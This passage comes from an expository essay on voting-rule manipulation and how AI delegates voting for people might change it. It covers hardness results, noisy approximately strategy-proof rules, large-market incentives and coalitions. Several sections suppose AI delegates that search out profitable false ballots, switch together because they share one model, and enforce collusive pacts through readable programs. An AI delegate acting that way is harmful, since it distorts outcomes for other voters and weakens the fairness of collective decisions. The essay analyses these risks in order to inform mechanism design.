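Structure in people's preferences can also weaken the defence. Faliszewski and Procaccia cite "The Shield That Never Was", which found that societies with single-peaked preferences are more open to manipulation. They concluded in their survey that all the evidence suggested that no reasonable rule is usually hard to manipulate, but that nobody had settled the matter for realistic preferences.

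### What delegates change

An AI delegate can't make an NP-hard problem easy. If a voting rule made profitable lies hard to find in typical elections, they would be hard for delegates to find too.

I think human impatience has protected most of today's elections from manipulation much better than NP-hardness has, and delegates remove that protection. A computer that tests a million ballots a second can try all 3.6 million rankings of ten options by brute force in under four seconds. Conitzer and colleagues anticipated this problem, arguing that an expert has to write the manipulation program only once and can then copy it to any number of agents, including those that represent unsophisticated voters. A delegate that can run code could use such a program without reasoning about the election. Whether language models find lies that help the people they represent without such a program is a separate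 question.

Delegates may also make hardness more relevant by making long ballots practical. Hardly anyone would rank 50 policy proposals, but a delegate could do it in seconds. Trying every possible ballot would be hopeless, and the worst-case guarantee for the instant-runoff search would also be weak, with a growth factor of about 28 billion. The original hardness theorems describe this kind of election. But Walsh's program handled large numbers of options easily, so I wouldn't rely on hardness as a defence here.

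Lack of information is a more promising obstacle. Conitzer and colleagues prove that if a rule is NP-hard to manipulate for a group of voters with unequal weights who know all the other ballots, then under weak assumptions it's also NP-hard for a single ordinary voter who is unsure how the others will vote. They find this somewhat reassuring because most voters are unsure. But the theorem again covers only the worst case, and only exact answers. A delegate could draw 10,000 plausible sets of ballots from its forecasts, test a promising lie against each, and usually estimate the lie's chance of success to within about one percentage point. This works well for a committee, but in a large electorate a single ballot so rarely changes the result that the delegate would need many more draws, and its principal would have little to gain.

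Organisers can try to make manipulation computationally harder by adding a preliminary round, described by Conitzer and Walsh, that pairs off the options and eliminates the loser of each pair. This makes many rules that are otherwise easy to manipulate NP-hard to manipulate, and harder still if the organisers draw the pairs after the ballots are in. Delaying the draw also has a practical advantage that doesn't depend on complexity theory, because delegates can't plan around pairs that haven't been drawn, although they can still look for the ballot that does best on average over all possible draws.

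Hardness could also make elections less fair. With 15 options, there are about 1.3 trillion possible ballots. If a rule left no better method than trying them all, a delegate that tested a million a second would need 15 days, and one with a thousand times the computing power would need 22 minutes. If voting closed a day after the other ballots became predictable, only principals with the more powerful delegate could benefit from lying. Under Borda, by contrast, the greedy procedure takes so little computation that every delegate could run it.

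## Approximate guarantees and how much they protect

Even if delegates can find profitable lies, organisers can try to make those lies hardly worth telling. Suppose no lie could improve a voter's chance of getting the result she wants by more than one in a thousand. To use such a lie, she would have to predict the other ballots, work out a false one of her own, and risk a worse result if she predicted wrongly. Most people wouldn't bother, so the rule might get honest ballots without being strategy-proof.

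Organisers can instead compromise on the result, using a rule under which lying never helps the liar and accepting a winner that only roughly matches the one they wanted. Procaccia worked out in 2010 how close the match can be, and the limits he found are one reason others turned to rules that allow small gains from lying.

### Honest ballots and rough results

Procaccia studied rules that score each option, such as plurality and Borda, and looked for strategy-proof lotteries whose winner has a high score on average. One of his lotteries draws a voter at random and then elects an option with probability proportional to the points on that voter's ballot. Under Borda with three options, the drawn voter's first choice wins with probability 2/3 and her second choice with probability 1/3. A voter's ballot matters only if she is drawn, and then the options she ranks higher have better chances,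 so she does best to rank the options honestly.

Taking all voters together, each option wins with probability proportional to its total score. For plurality, this is random dictatorship. Suppose 600 people vote and four options get 300, 100, 100 and 100 first places. The leader wins half the time, and the winner has 200 votes on average, which is two thirds of the leader's 300. No other split among four options gives a worse ratio. With $m$ options, Procaccia's calculation leads to a guaranteed share of

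$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{m}+1}.$$

With 100 options, this guarantee is only 18%, and no strategy-proof lottery can improve on it by more than a constant factor. By Gibbard's theorem, any such lottery randomly picks a rule that either depends on one voter's ballot or chooses between two fixed options. With many options, some seldom appear in these pairs. Suppose one of these options is backed by the fraction $1/\sqrt{m}$ of voters whom the lottery draws least often, while everyone else spreads their votes evenly over the others. That option then has about $\sqrt{m}$ times as many votes as any rival, but it wins with probability at most about $2/\sqrt{m}$.

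For Borda, the guaranteed share is slightly above one half. Picking an option uniformly at random already guarantees one half, because the average option always has half of the highest possible Borda score. In the lunch vote, where wine wins with 11 points, Procaccia's lottery elects a drink with 9.2 points on average, compared with 9 for a random pick.

Procaccia proved that no strategy-proof lottery does much better than a random draw when there are many options. In an example with 99 voters and 100 options, every voter ranks the same special option at a random place in their top ten, and the other options rotate so that each appears at nearly every rank. The special option gets at least 8,910 points, and each of the others gets at most 4,950. But a single ballot doesn't reveal which of its top ten is special, so a lottery that uses one ballot elects the special option with probability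 at most 1/10. A lottery that compares two options includes it in the comparison with probability at most 2/100.

### Adding noise to an ordinary rule

Birrell and Pass (2011), in *Approximately Strategy-Proof Voting*, gave up exact honesty instead. They measure each voter's utility on a scale from 0 to 1 and call a randomized rule $g$ *ε-strategy-proof* if

$$E[u_i(g(Q_i, P_{-i}))] - E[u_i(g(P_i, P_{-i}))] \leq \varepsilon$$

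for every voter, every true ranking $P_i$, every lie $Q_i$, all ballots of the others, and all utilities that fit the true ranking. In words, no lie is ever worth more than ε on average.

This relaxation doesn't help deterministic rules. If a lie changes the winner from y to x, a liar who values x at 1 and y at 0 gains 1. Birrell and Pass therefore add noise to a deterministic rule.

1. For each of the $k$ options, count the fewest ballots that would have to change for it to win. This is the option's distance $d$. The actual winner has distance 0.
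2. Give each option the weight $1 - \xi d$, or 0 if that is negative, where $\xi = \varepsilon / (k(k+1+\varepsilon))$.
3. Draw the winner with probability proportional to the weights.

The rationale for this distance is that real elections lose and misread ballots. An option that would have won had a few ballots been different is close to the right answer, in the sense that a recount might have elected it.

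One voter can change any distance by at most 1, and therefore any weight by at most $\xi$ and the sum of the weights by at most $k\xi$. Since the winner alone contributes 1 to the sum, the probability of any one option changes by at most

$$\frac{\xi + k\xi}{1 - k\xi} = \frac{\varepsilon}{k}.$$

A voter gains only to the extent that probability moves towards options she likes. If there are $k$ options and none is worth more than 1 to her, she can't gain more than ε.

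Birrell and Pass apply this to an election with 100 million voters, three options and ε = 0.001. An option cannot be elected once its distance reaches $1/\xi$, about 12,000 ballots. They round this up to 12,500 and conclude that the rule always elects the right option if it wins by at least 12,500 votes.

That is correct if the margin counts ballots that would have to change. But under plurality, a ballot that moves from the leader to the runner-up cuts the lead by two. A lead of 12,500 disappears after about 6,250 changes, and the noisy rule would elect the runner-up about one time in three. The safe lead is roughly 24,000 votes, or 25,000 with their rounding, which is still a tiny part of 100 million.

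Small groups fare much worse. In the nine-person lunch vote under plurality, with ties going to milk, beer is one ballot away from winning and wine is two. Even with a generous ε of 0.1, the noisy rule elects milk with probability 33.6%, beer with 33.3% and wine with 33.1%, which is almost the same as choosing uniformly at random.

A second version of the rule makes the weights shrink exponentially with distance, a technique from research on protecting privacy in published statistics. With 100 million voters and ε = 0.005, it has at least a 99.999% chance of electing an option within 5,000 ballots of the right one.

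If a voting rule isn't strategy-proof, no approximately strategy-proof version of it can agree with it nearly all the time in every election. Suppose the original rule would elect y, but one voter can lie and make it elect x, which she prefers. If the noisy version agrees with the original with probability at least $p$ in both cases, lying raises her chance of getting x or something she likes at least as much from at most $1-p$ to at least $p$. She may value each of those outcomes at 1 and the rest at 0, in which case she gains at least $2p-1$ by lying, so ε must be at least that large. With ε = 0.05, the noisy version must therefore disagree with the original rule at least 47.5% of the time in some very close election.

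### How small the reward can get

Birrell and Pass also state that if ε is below $1/(nk^3)$, where $n$ is the number of voters, only the mixtures in Gibbard's theorem remain. Their theorem is too strong as printed. A counterexample is the rule that uses random dictatorship with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and plurality with probability ε. A lie can help only in the plurality part, so it gains at most ε, however small ε is. Yet the rule isn't one of Gibbard's mixtures, because plurality depends on all the voters and all the options at once. The proof goes wrong by considering only voters whose utilities are evenly spaced, whereas Gibbard's theorem requires honesty to be optimal for every set of utilities.

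A threshold near $1/n$ does exist for rules that follow plurality closely. Suppose 45 of 100 voters put b first, 35 put a first, and 20 rank the options c, a, b. A rule that always elects an option leading by ten votes or more, and never elects one that is far behind, elects b. If the 20 supporters of c switch to a one at a time, a ends up leading 55 to 45 and is certain to win. Its chance of winning rises from 0 to 1 over 20 switches, so at least one switch raises it by 0.05 or more. The voter who makes that switch gains 0.05 by lying if she likes a nearly as much as c and values b at 0.

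With $n$ voters in the same proportions, the largest gain is at least $5/n$. The noisy rule can match this accuracy with an ε of about $240/n$, which is within a constant factor of the best possible, but the guarantee only becomes meaningful with thousands of voters.

### Pricing a lie in honest votes

Utilities are hard to use here because organisers see only rankings. *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?* (Berker, Conitzer and colleagues, 2026) avoids them by comparing a lie with extra honest votes. It defines a rule's *manipulation leverage* as the number of extra copies of her true ballot a voter would need to always do at least as well as she would with her best lie. A strategy-proof rule has a leverage of 0.

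In the Borda election with three voters, voter 1 truly ranks the options a, b, c, d, but can get a elected by ranking b lower than that. If voter 1 had voted truthfully, two more people voting a, b, c, d would also have elected a, with 13 points to b's 12. Berker and colleagues prove that under Borda, with $m$ options, $m-2$ such extra votes are always enough to match what a voter can achieve by misreporting, no matter how many people vote.

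Plurality is much worse in this respect. Suppose 500 people vote for a, 500 vote for b, ties go to b, and one more voter ranks the options c, a, b. She can elect a by voting for it. If she votes honestly, she needs 500 extra votes for c to change the result. Under instant-runoff, the leverage is $n-1$, nearly the whole electorate. Hardness proofs show that a profitable lie is harder to find under instant-runoff than under Borda, but such a lie can also be worth far more.

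Berker and colleagues also prove that any rule that treats voters alike and allows every option to win has leverage of at least $m-2$ for some size of electorate. Borda is therefore optimal by this measure. They suggest that a voter with limited time might do better to drive like-minded neighbours to the polls than to search for a lie. A principal whose delegate does the searching doesn't have this reason to be honest, because lying then takes less effort than driving even one neighbour.

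### Honest in a large enough market

ε-strategy-proofness covers the worst case, in which a voter happens to know every other ballot. Azevedo and Budish (2016), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, relax this too. In their setting, a participant knows roughly how other people's reports are distributed but not what each person reports. Let $\varphi^n(t, m)$ be the lottery over outcomes that she faces if she reports $t$ and the other $n-1$ people draw their reports independently from a distribution $m$. A mechanism is *strategy-proof in the large* if, for every $m$ that gives each possible report some chance, and every ε > 0,

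$$u(\varphi^n(t', m)) - u(\varphi^n(t, m)) \leq \varepsilon$$

once $n$ is large enough, where $t$ is her true type, $t'$ is any lie and $u$ is her utility.

Azevedo and Budish use coin tosses to explain the role of independence. If a thousand people each toss a fair coin, the number of heads is uncertain, and one person's toss hardly affects the odds of any particular total. If exactly half of the others were sure to get heads, one toss would decide which side had the majority. When reports are independent, a participant in a large market can treat prices, or anything else that depends on the totals, as beyond her control. Whether a mechanism meets the definition then depends on whether she would still want to lie.

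Auctions for government bonds show the difference. If each winner pays their own bid, a bidder who values the bonds at 100 but expects them to sell at 95 shouldn't bid 100, even if she's too small to affect the price. If all winners pay the same market-clearing price, she can bid what the bonds are worth to her, because her bid hardly changes what she pays. Azevedo and Budish sort many real mechanisms by this distinction.

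| Task | Lying can pay in any size of market | Honesty is optimal in the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Selling many identical items | Winners pay their own bids | Winners pay one common price |
| Giving students courses | Bidding with points; Harvard Business School's draft | Wharton's system of computed prices |
| Matching doctors and hospitals | Priority matching, which favours pairs who rank each other highly | Deferred acceptance, in which hospitals hold offers provisionally |

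For every mechanism they place in the first group, they cite evidence that people misreported and that this did harm. For example, students at Harvard Business School misreported which courses they wanted and ended up worse off than if they had misreported optimally. By contrast, studies of common-price bond auctions found that bidders hardly shaded their bids, even in auctions with as few as 13 bidders. Wharton tells its students to report their true preferences because each is one of 1,600 and can't influence prices.

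This pattern supports Azevedo and Budish's definition, though they already knew much of the evidence when they proposed it. People sometimes misreport under strategy-proof mechanisms too, so behaviour depends on more than incentives.

For elections, the definition is too weak to be useful. Azevedo and Budish prove that a mechanism meets it if nobody prefers another participant's outcome to their own. This condition always holds in an election because everybody gets the same winner. Any voting rule that treats voters alike therefore meets the definition, provided its results converge as the electorate grows. Plurality and Borda both meet it, so we can't use it to tell which is safer.

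The proof does bound the gain, which shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Suppose a voter in a plurality election ranks c first, a second and b third, and each of 10,000 other voters backs a or b with equal probability. The others tie with probability 0.8%. If ties go to b, voting for a instead of c raises a's chance of winning by 0.8 percentage points.

### A proxy for every participant

Azevedo and Budish show how to convert many of the mechanisms in the table's first group into ones that are strategy-proof in the large, using software that plays for the participants.

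The main example is the Boston mechanism for assigning school places, simplified to a single round. Each family names one school. If a school has too many applicants, a draw decides who gets in, and the losers get no place. Suppose schools A and B have 300 places each and 1,000 families apply. All of them prefer A and value it at 1. B is worth 0.5 to 600 families and 0.8 to the other 400. If every family honestly names A, each has a 30% chance of a place and B stays empty. In equilibrium, the 400 families who value B at 0.8 name B.

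| Families | Expected value of naming A | Expected value of naming B |
|---|---|---|
| 600 who value B at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 400 who value B at 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

This is a good result, but families can reach it only if they can predict the odds. With proxies, families report how much they value each school. The software works out how these reports are distributed, finds the equilibrium for a population with that distribution, and uses it to choose the school named in each family's application. A family that lied about its values would get an application suited to a family with different values.

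Myerson's mediator also plays an equilibrium on people's behalf, but it needs the distribution of preferences in advance, whereas this software gets it from the reports. The software also works when other people lie, because all the proxies act on the same reports. If half the families lie, the actual odds at each school result from those lies, and an honest family still gets the best application at those odds.

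The voter in a three-person plurality election gained by lying to her strategic delegate because her lie changed how another delegate voted. With thousands of participants, one report hardly changes what the proxies do. The construction also requires, at least in its basic form, that outcomes change smoothly with the distribution of preferences. Azevedo and Budish warn that participants may find such a system opaque and have trouble stating precise values.

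AI delegates could help with the second problem by asking good questions. But the proof assumes that one system computes an equilibrium for everyone. Delegates from competing providers, each working from its own data, would bring back the guesswork that the proxies remove.

### Exact honesty with uncertain voters

The gain from lying shrinks as electorates grow, but *Manipulation in elections with uncertain preferences* (McLennan, 2011) showed that it is almost impossible to remove completely, even for voters who are unsure about the others' preferences. Suppose each voter believes that the others draw their rankings independently from some distribution, and honesty has to be optimal whatever that distribution is. If there are at least three options, and the rule treats voters alike and never elects an option when everyone prefers the same alternative to it, the rule must be random dictatorship.

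*Stronger Impossibility Results for Strategy-Proof Voting with i.i.d. Beliefs* (Leung, Lui and Pass, 2018) allows the rule to make unpopular choices with a small probability $\varepsilon$. It requires only that each option have some profile in which everyone ranks it first and it wins with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. Even with this allowance, every option's chance of winning must be within a constant multiple of $\varepsilon$ of its chance under random dictatorship.

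These theorems show that uncertainty about other voters can't make up for the lack of a strategy-proof rule if honesty has to be exactly optimal. They are consistent with the results for large markets, which allow a small gain from misreporting at every market size.

*Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (Leung, Lui and Pass, 2018) offers a way out that depends on how people think. Someone might put a candidate's support at 40% or 45%, but hardly at 41.37%. A belief is *α-coarse* if all its probabilities lie on an evenly spaced grid with steps of at least α. For voters with such beliefs, Leung and colleagues modify plurality:

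1. If one option leads all the others by a clear margin, of roughly $\sqrt{n}$ votes, it wins.
2. Otherwise, remove every option that trails the leader by more than this margin.
3. Recount the ballots among the options that are left, and repeat. If nothing more drops out, use ordinary plurality.

The voter who ranks c, a, b and expects the others to split evenly between a and b should vote for a under ordinary plurality. Under the modified rule, c almost certainly drops out in the first round and a and b stay in, so her honest ballot counts for a anyway. A coarse belief also rules out differences in expected support that are too small for the margin to separate reliably. In a large enough electorate, a voter therefore gains only an exponentially small amount by lying.

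Leung and colleagues then remove the small gain that lying could still bring. With a tiny probability, their final rule switches to a lottery in which any lie strictly lowers the voter's expected utility. The expected loss from this lottery outweighs the gain from lying, so honesty is exactly optimal, provided that voters' utilities, like their beliefs, are coarse. The rule would work on a delegate that takes every gain, however small, as long as its beliefs are coarse.

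Leung and colleagues note that common ways of learning from data produce estimates on a grid whose step is inversely proportional to the number of observations. Someone who has talked to 50 neighbours can distinguish steps of about 2%, while a provider with data on a million people can distinguish steps of one in a million. The guarantee requires the electorate to be large compared with the number of steps, so if the provider's data grow along with the electorate, the electorate may never be large enough.

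Nuñez and Pivato (2019), in *Truth-revealing voting rules for large populations*, also use a lottery. For any rule without chance, they design a lottery-based rule that gives every voter a reason to be honest and elects the same option as the original rule with a probability as close to 1 as desired. This guarantee, too, holds only when the population is large enough.

### Would a delegate ignore a small gain?

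Birrell and Pass give three reasons why people might pass up a gain of ε from lying. Lying can feel bad, finding a good lie takes effort, and cautious people may not act on a small and uncertain benefit. How well these reasons protect against misreporting depends on whether a person or an AI delegate fills in the ballot.

Suppose a voter would pay €1,000 to replace the option she likes least with her favourite. With ε = 0.001, a lie is worth at most €1 to her, too little to justify spending an evening looking for it. Her delegate can look for one in a fraction of a second using the greedy procedure for Borda, and it can vote as often as she likes. If delegates made it practical to vote on a thousand small questions a year, gains of 0.001 on each could add up to as much as changing the result of one vote from her least preferred option to her favourite.

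Noise can even make lies easier to find. Under ordinary plurality, switching a vote from c to a usually changes nothing, and the voter can't tell in advance when it will. Under the noisy rule, the same switch improves a's chance on average whenever a and b are both within range. In the example with 100 million voters, it adds about one chance in 100,000 if a and b are level. This gain is far below the permitted ε and worth about one cent to the voter with €1,000 at stake, but a delegate can get it without any search by following the rule of thumb of voting for the better of the two front runners.

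Some evidence points the other way. Bidders for government bonds are often professionals with a lot of money at stake, yet they seem to ignore the small gains available from strategic bidding in uniform-price auctions. Perhaps even experts find some gains too small to be worth their time. An AI delegate has few other demands on its time, so it may pursue gains that these bidders ignore.

Providers could train delegates to refuse to lie for small gains, which would restore, in another form, the psychological deterrent to lying. To get around this, a principal would have to find the lie herself, so the training might work quite well for people who don't use a second AI system to look for lies.

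### When delegates share a model

Independence matters in most of these results for uncertain voters, and it is a weaker assumption than it may seem. Suppose a million other people choose between a and b, and consider three beliefs a voter might have about them.

| Belief about the others | Chance that they tie |
|---|---|
| Each backs a with probability 0.5 | 1 in 1,250 |
| Each backs a with probability 0.51 | about 1 in $10^{90}$ |
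| Each backs a with the same unknown probability, between 0.49 and 0.53 | 1 in 40,000 |

In the third case, the others' votes aren't independent from the voter's point of view, because learning one of them tells her something about the rest. Leung and colleagues, who take this kind of example from Chamberlain and Rothschild, point out that their guarantee still holds, because if honesty is optimal for each possible probability, it's also optimal for someone who doesn't know which one is right. So the results can still hold when a news story sways everybody, or when a shared model biases all its users' ballots, as long as the ballots are independent once we know about the story or the bias.

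Delegates built on one model could break this weaker condition as well, in two ways. First, a delegate may know many of the other reports, whereas Azevedo and Budish assume that participants know only the distribution of reports. If a provider fills in 9,000 of the other 10,000 ballots, and its delegates share information or can work out what their copies will do, only 1,000 ballots remain uncertain. When the known ballots split evenly between a and b, the chance of a tie rises from 0.8% to 2.5%, and the provider can tell its delegates to lie only when it sees such a split.

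Delegates may also switch together. Suppose 10,000 people vote independently for a or b with equal probability, and another 300 rank the options c, a, b. If one of these 300 votes for a instead of c, she raises a's chance of winning by at most 0.8 percentage points. But if all 300 use the same model and give it the same facts, any reason for one delegate to switch applies to all of them. If they all switch, they add 300 votes to a's lead over b, which would otherwise typically be within about 100 votes of zero. a's chance of winning rises from about 50% to 99.9%, although the delegates control less than 3% of the votes.

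This is the coin example with a thousand people reading the same coin. It follows from the mathematics and isn't a measurement of real delegates, whose choices may differ because their principals tell them different things. Birrell and Pass give a bound for groups, but it weakens with the square of the group's size, which is a factor of 90,000 for 300 delegates.

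## What theory says when delegates act together

Strategy-proofness and its approximate versions limit what one voter can gain while every other ballot stays the same. They do not limit what 300 delegates can gain by all switching from c to a. Theorists cover such cases by applying the same test to coalitions, which are sets of voters or delegates that choose their ballots jointly.

Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2026), in *Obvious group manipulations in voting*, give the usual definition. Let $P_C$ be the true rankings of the members of a coalition $C$, and $P_{-C}$ everyone else's ballots. A voting rule $f$ is *group strategy-proof* if no coalition has false ballots $Q_C$ for which

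$$f(Q_C, P_{-C}) \succ_i f(P_C, P_{-C}) \quad \text{for every member } i \text{ of } C.$$

A rule is group strategy-proof if no coalition can misreport in a way that makes every member better off, even if some members still vote honestly. A single voter counts as a coalition, so a group strategy-proof rule is also strategy-proof. If voters can hold any ranking and at least three options can win, only dictatorships are group strategy-proof. Any coalition that changes a dictatorship's result must include the dictator, who cannot gain because she already gets her favourite.

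The test is harder to pass if coalition members can pay each other. Le Breton and Zaporozhets (2006), in *On the Equivalence of Coalitional and Individual Strategy-Proofness Properties*, explain that a coalition without side payments can only coordinate its reports. With side payments, it can pursue its members' total gain, since those who win can compensate those who lose. Even a dictatorship then fails the test. If the dictator prefers a to b by €10 and her neighbour would give €100 for b, he can pay her €50 to name b. A majority vote between two options also fails if people can buy votes. It passes without payments because everyone who wants the other result is already voting for it.

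### Which escapes survive a coalition

Under the median rule, no group can misreport together in a way that benefits all its members, as long as preferences are single-peaked and nobody pays anybody. In the lunch vote, where wine lies between milk and beer, wine is the middle favourite. If every member of a group would rather have milk, milk must already be their favourite, so they have nothing useful to misreport. A majority favour wine or beer, and their ballots keep the middle favourite from moving towards milk. The same argument applies to a group that would rather have beer. Arribillaga and colleagues note that any strategy-proof rule for single-peaked preferences is also group strategy-proof.

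The rule that elects whichever option beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote is also group strategy-proof, provided such an option always exists. If x wins and every member of a coalition prefers y, then the majority that prefers x to y lies outside the coalition, so y still loses to x whatever the coalition reports. *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains* (Brandt, Lederer and Tausch, 2023) characterises the group strategy-proof rules that choose by lottery under this assumption. However, a coalition might submit ballots that create a cycle with no such winner, and the organisers would then need some other way of choosing.

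Voting on one issue at a time is less robust to coordination. Suppose a committee of three, Dana, Emil and Fay, votes yes or no on a park and on a library. The park is worth 10 to Dana and −6 to each of the others. The library is worth 10 to Emil and −6 to each of the others. If all three vote honestly, each project loses two to one, and no member can gain by lying alone. But if Dana and Emil both vote for both projects, both pass. Dana and Emil each gain 4, and Fay loses 12.

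Random dictatorship, the lottery that draws one of $n$ ballots and elects its top option, is strategy-proof but fails for a pair of voters. Suppose their favourites are a and b, each worth 1 to one of them and 0 to the other, and both value c at 0.9. If they are honest, the draw picks a voter's own ballot with probability $1/n$, so the two ballots are worth $1/n$ to each of them. If both name c, either ballot produces it, and each gets

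$$\frac{2}{n} \times 0.9 = \frac{1.8}{n}.$$

This lie needn't hurt anyone. If the other voters also prefer c to a and to b, everyone gains from it.

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which charges people for the loss their presence causes others, fails in a more damaging way. Suppose three people value option B at €10 each and two value option A at €5 each. If everyone reports honestly, B wins by €30 to €10. If the two who want A each report €40, A wins by €80 to €30. A would still win by €40 to €30 if either one of them were absent, so neither changes the result alone and neither pays anything. The group ends up with an option worth €10 in total instead of one worth €30.

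Green and Laffont (1979), in *On Coalition Incentive Compatibility*, proved that for any coalition size above one, no mechanism in this family is safe against coalitions of that size. They also examined how much a coalition should exaggerate when it doesn't know the other reports. A bigger exaggeration wins more often but can lead to large bills. In the example, if the other side had reported €50 in total, each of the two would have paid €10 for something worth €5. In a large population, a coalition of $n$ people does best when each member reports about $n$ times the members' average value. People who collude without talking would have to guess $n$, which Green and Laffont saw as an obstacle to tacit collusion. A provider doesn't have to guess, because it knows how many of its delegates are taking part.

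### Who would break the agreement

Under random dictatorship, each of the two voters who agreed on c would do better by breaking the agreement. The table gives one voter's expected utility from each of the two ballots, in units of $1/n$.

| | Partner names c | Partner names his favourite |
|---|---|---|
| She names c | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| She names her favourite | 1.9 | 1 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma: each person does better by naming their favourite whatever the other does, but if both do it, both end up worse off than if neither had. Coalitions face a similar difficulty under any strategy-proof procedure, because a member never loses by returning to an honest report. In the example with €40 reports, a member who backs out still gets A and pays nothing, while the partner pays €25.

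Le Breton and Zaporozhets advise caution when a rule fails the group test, because some threats aren't credible. Under a weaker standard, *coalition-proofness*, a plan doesn't count if some of its members would want to abandon it for a better one. This rules out the pact over c but not the pact to report €40, since neither member gains by leaving it.

The Borda election with three voters gives an example of an agreement that needs no enforcement. After voter 1 buries b, voters 2 and 3 can restore b as the sole winner only if exactly one of them buries a. If both do, b ties with c.

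Suppose voters 2 and 3 value b at 1, a at 0.6 and c at 0, and ties go to c. Each has a separate delegate, and the two delegates are alike, so each buries a with the same probability. In equilibrium this probability is 2/7, and a wins 51% of the time, b 41% and c 8%. No common probability would give b more than a 50% chance. A shared delegate can have voter 2 bury a and leave voter 3's ballot unchanged, which elects b for certain. Neither voter would then gain by changing his ballot, and b is also the candidate that three honest ballots would have elected.

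Software can enforce the less stable agreements. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) builds on an idea that Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. Each player submits a program, and the programs read each other's code before they act. In a *program equilibrium*, no player could do better by submitting a different program. The two voters who like c could both submit this program: "Name c if the other program is identical to this one; otherwise name my principal's favourite." Each voter then gets 1.8, in the units of the table. If one of them submits anything else, the other's program names its own principal's favourite, and the voter who switched gets at most 1.

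That program would not cooperate with a copy that had one extra space in it. Later designs look for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate, and two such programs do cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs. In practice, according to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), analysing programs was so fragile in a 2013 tournament that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. Language models may be better at it. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) reports that they write programs that parse an opponent's code and adapt to it.

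Delegates rarely have full access to each other's code, and may know only that they come from the same company or model family. Duclaux and colleagues extend the theory to this kind of partial knowledge. In their simulations of the Prisoner's Dilemma, programs that received more information about each other cooperated more. Organisers who make delegates publish their code so that principals can check it may therefore also give the delegates a way to enforce a pact. Experiments are needed to show whether AI agents collude when they get the chance.

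### How many members a coalition needs

Birrell and Pass extended the guarantee for their noisy voting rule to coalitions. Under this rule, one changed ballot raises anybody's expected utility by at most ε, including that of people who didn't change theirs. Now let a coalition of $t$ members change its ballots one at a time. Each of the $t$ changes gains each of the $t$ members at most ε, so their combined gain is at most

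$$t \times t \times \varepsilon = t^2\varepsilon.$$

Utilities run from 0 to 1, so $t$ members cannot gain more than $t$ in total. At ε = 0.001, the bound reaches this maximum with 1,000 members, so it guarantees nothing for groups of that size or larger.

The rule itself does better than the guarantee. In the election with 100 million voters and three options, suppose a and b are level and c is far behind. If 1,000 supporters of c switch to a, a's chance of winning rises from 50% to about 51% under the rule's formula. To make a certain to win, about 24,000 would have to switch, which is still only one voter in 4,000.

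Organisers could strengthen the guarantee by adding more noise, but the amount needed grows with the square of the coalition's size. To keep the average gain of 1,000 colluding voters below 0.001, the construction needs a rule that can elect an option 12 million ballots away from winning.

Ordinary voting rules have no such noise, and whether a coalition can change the result depends mainly on how its size compares with the square root of the number of voters. If 10,000 people each toss a coin to choose between a and b, the lead is typically about 100 votes, because the votes for a and b mostly cancel out. A coalition much smaller than 100 can seldom change the result, while a much larger one usually can. Faliszewski and Procaccia describe proofs of this for a broad class of rules that includes Borda, Copeland and instant-runoff.

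Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2012), in *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power*, studied coalitions of $c\sqrt{n}$ members among $n$ voters. A coalition's chance of controlling the result rises smoothly with $c$. Their proof gives a very conservative bound. For three options and random ballots, it requires about $464\sqrt{n}$ members to guarantee a 95% chance of being able to elect any option, which is 4.6 million people in an electorate of 100 million. Simulations suggest that far fewer are enough. In *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (2010), a coalition of about $\sqrt{n}$ could elect a candidate chosen at random about half the time.

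These results concern whether a coalition can change the outcome, but its members also need a reason to do so. *The Impact of a Coalition* (Xia, 2022) considers coalitions of at most $B$ voters who would all gain from misreporting. With $n$ voters casting random ballots, the probability that such a coalition exists grows in proportion to $B/\sqrt{n}$ under many common rules, until it levels off. Making the last-place option win is much less likely. With three options and 10,000 voters, the probability that a coalition of at most ten can manipulate profitably is roughly one in ten, but the probability that it can make the last-place option win is only about one in a hundred, ignoring constant factors.

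Finding the right ballots can be harder for a group than for one voter. Faliszewski and Procaccia report that manipulating the maximin rule is easy for a single voter but NP-hard for two. For Borda, however, a greedy method either finds the ballots a coalition needs or would find them if the coalition had one more member. Under rules like Borda, a coalition well above $\sqrt{n}$ hardly needs to search. Its members all rank the option they want first and divide the last places equally among its rivals, so that they don't bury one rival so heavily that another wins.

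### When the leader's lead is more than luck

The square-root threshold applies only when the race is close. If option a leads option b by 52% to 48% among a million voters, a coalition of 1,000 cannot overturn the 40,000-vote lead. Mossel and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that every option keeps a real chance of winning however large the electorate is.

Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, asks how much agreement among voters it takes to stop coalitions of any size from manipulating the result. In the model, each voter adopts one particular ranking with probability θ and otherwise picks a ranking at random. Under plurality with four options, the threshold is θ = 0.2. At that level, the leading option gets 20% of the vote plus a quarter of the remaining 80%, or 40% in all. Half of the remaining 80%, also 40%, prefer a given rival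 to the leader, so they can elect the rival by all voting for it only if θ is below 0.2.

| Options | Plurality | Two-round voting | Instant-runoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 5.9% | any θ above 0 |
| 10 | 28.6% | 14.9% | any θ above 0 |

The table gives the level of agreement above which the chance of a successful coalition falls to zero in a large electorate. On data from Netflix and the electoral reform group FairVote, the model ranked most rules accurately by how often coalitions could manipulate them.

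Instant-runoff resists coalitions best, even though a single voter can sometimes have as much influence under it as nearly the whole electorate. It does well because a popular compromise is hard to eliminate. *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation* (2025) introduces the idea of an option c that has more than an equal share of first places in every possible set of remaining options. That means more than a third with three options left and more than half with two. Suppose a coalition wants d to win instead. While d is still in the race, none of the coalition's members would honestly rank c first, so c's honest supporters are all outside the coalition. Their votes alone keep c above the average in every round, so it can't come last.

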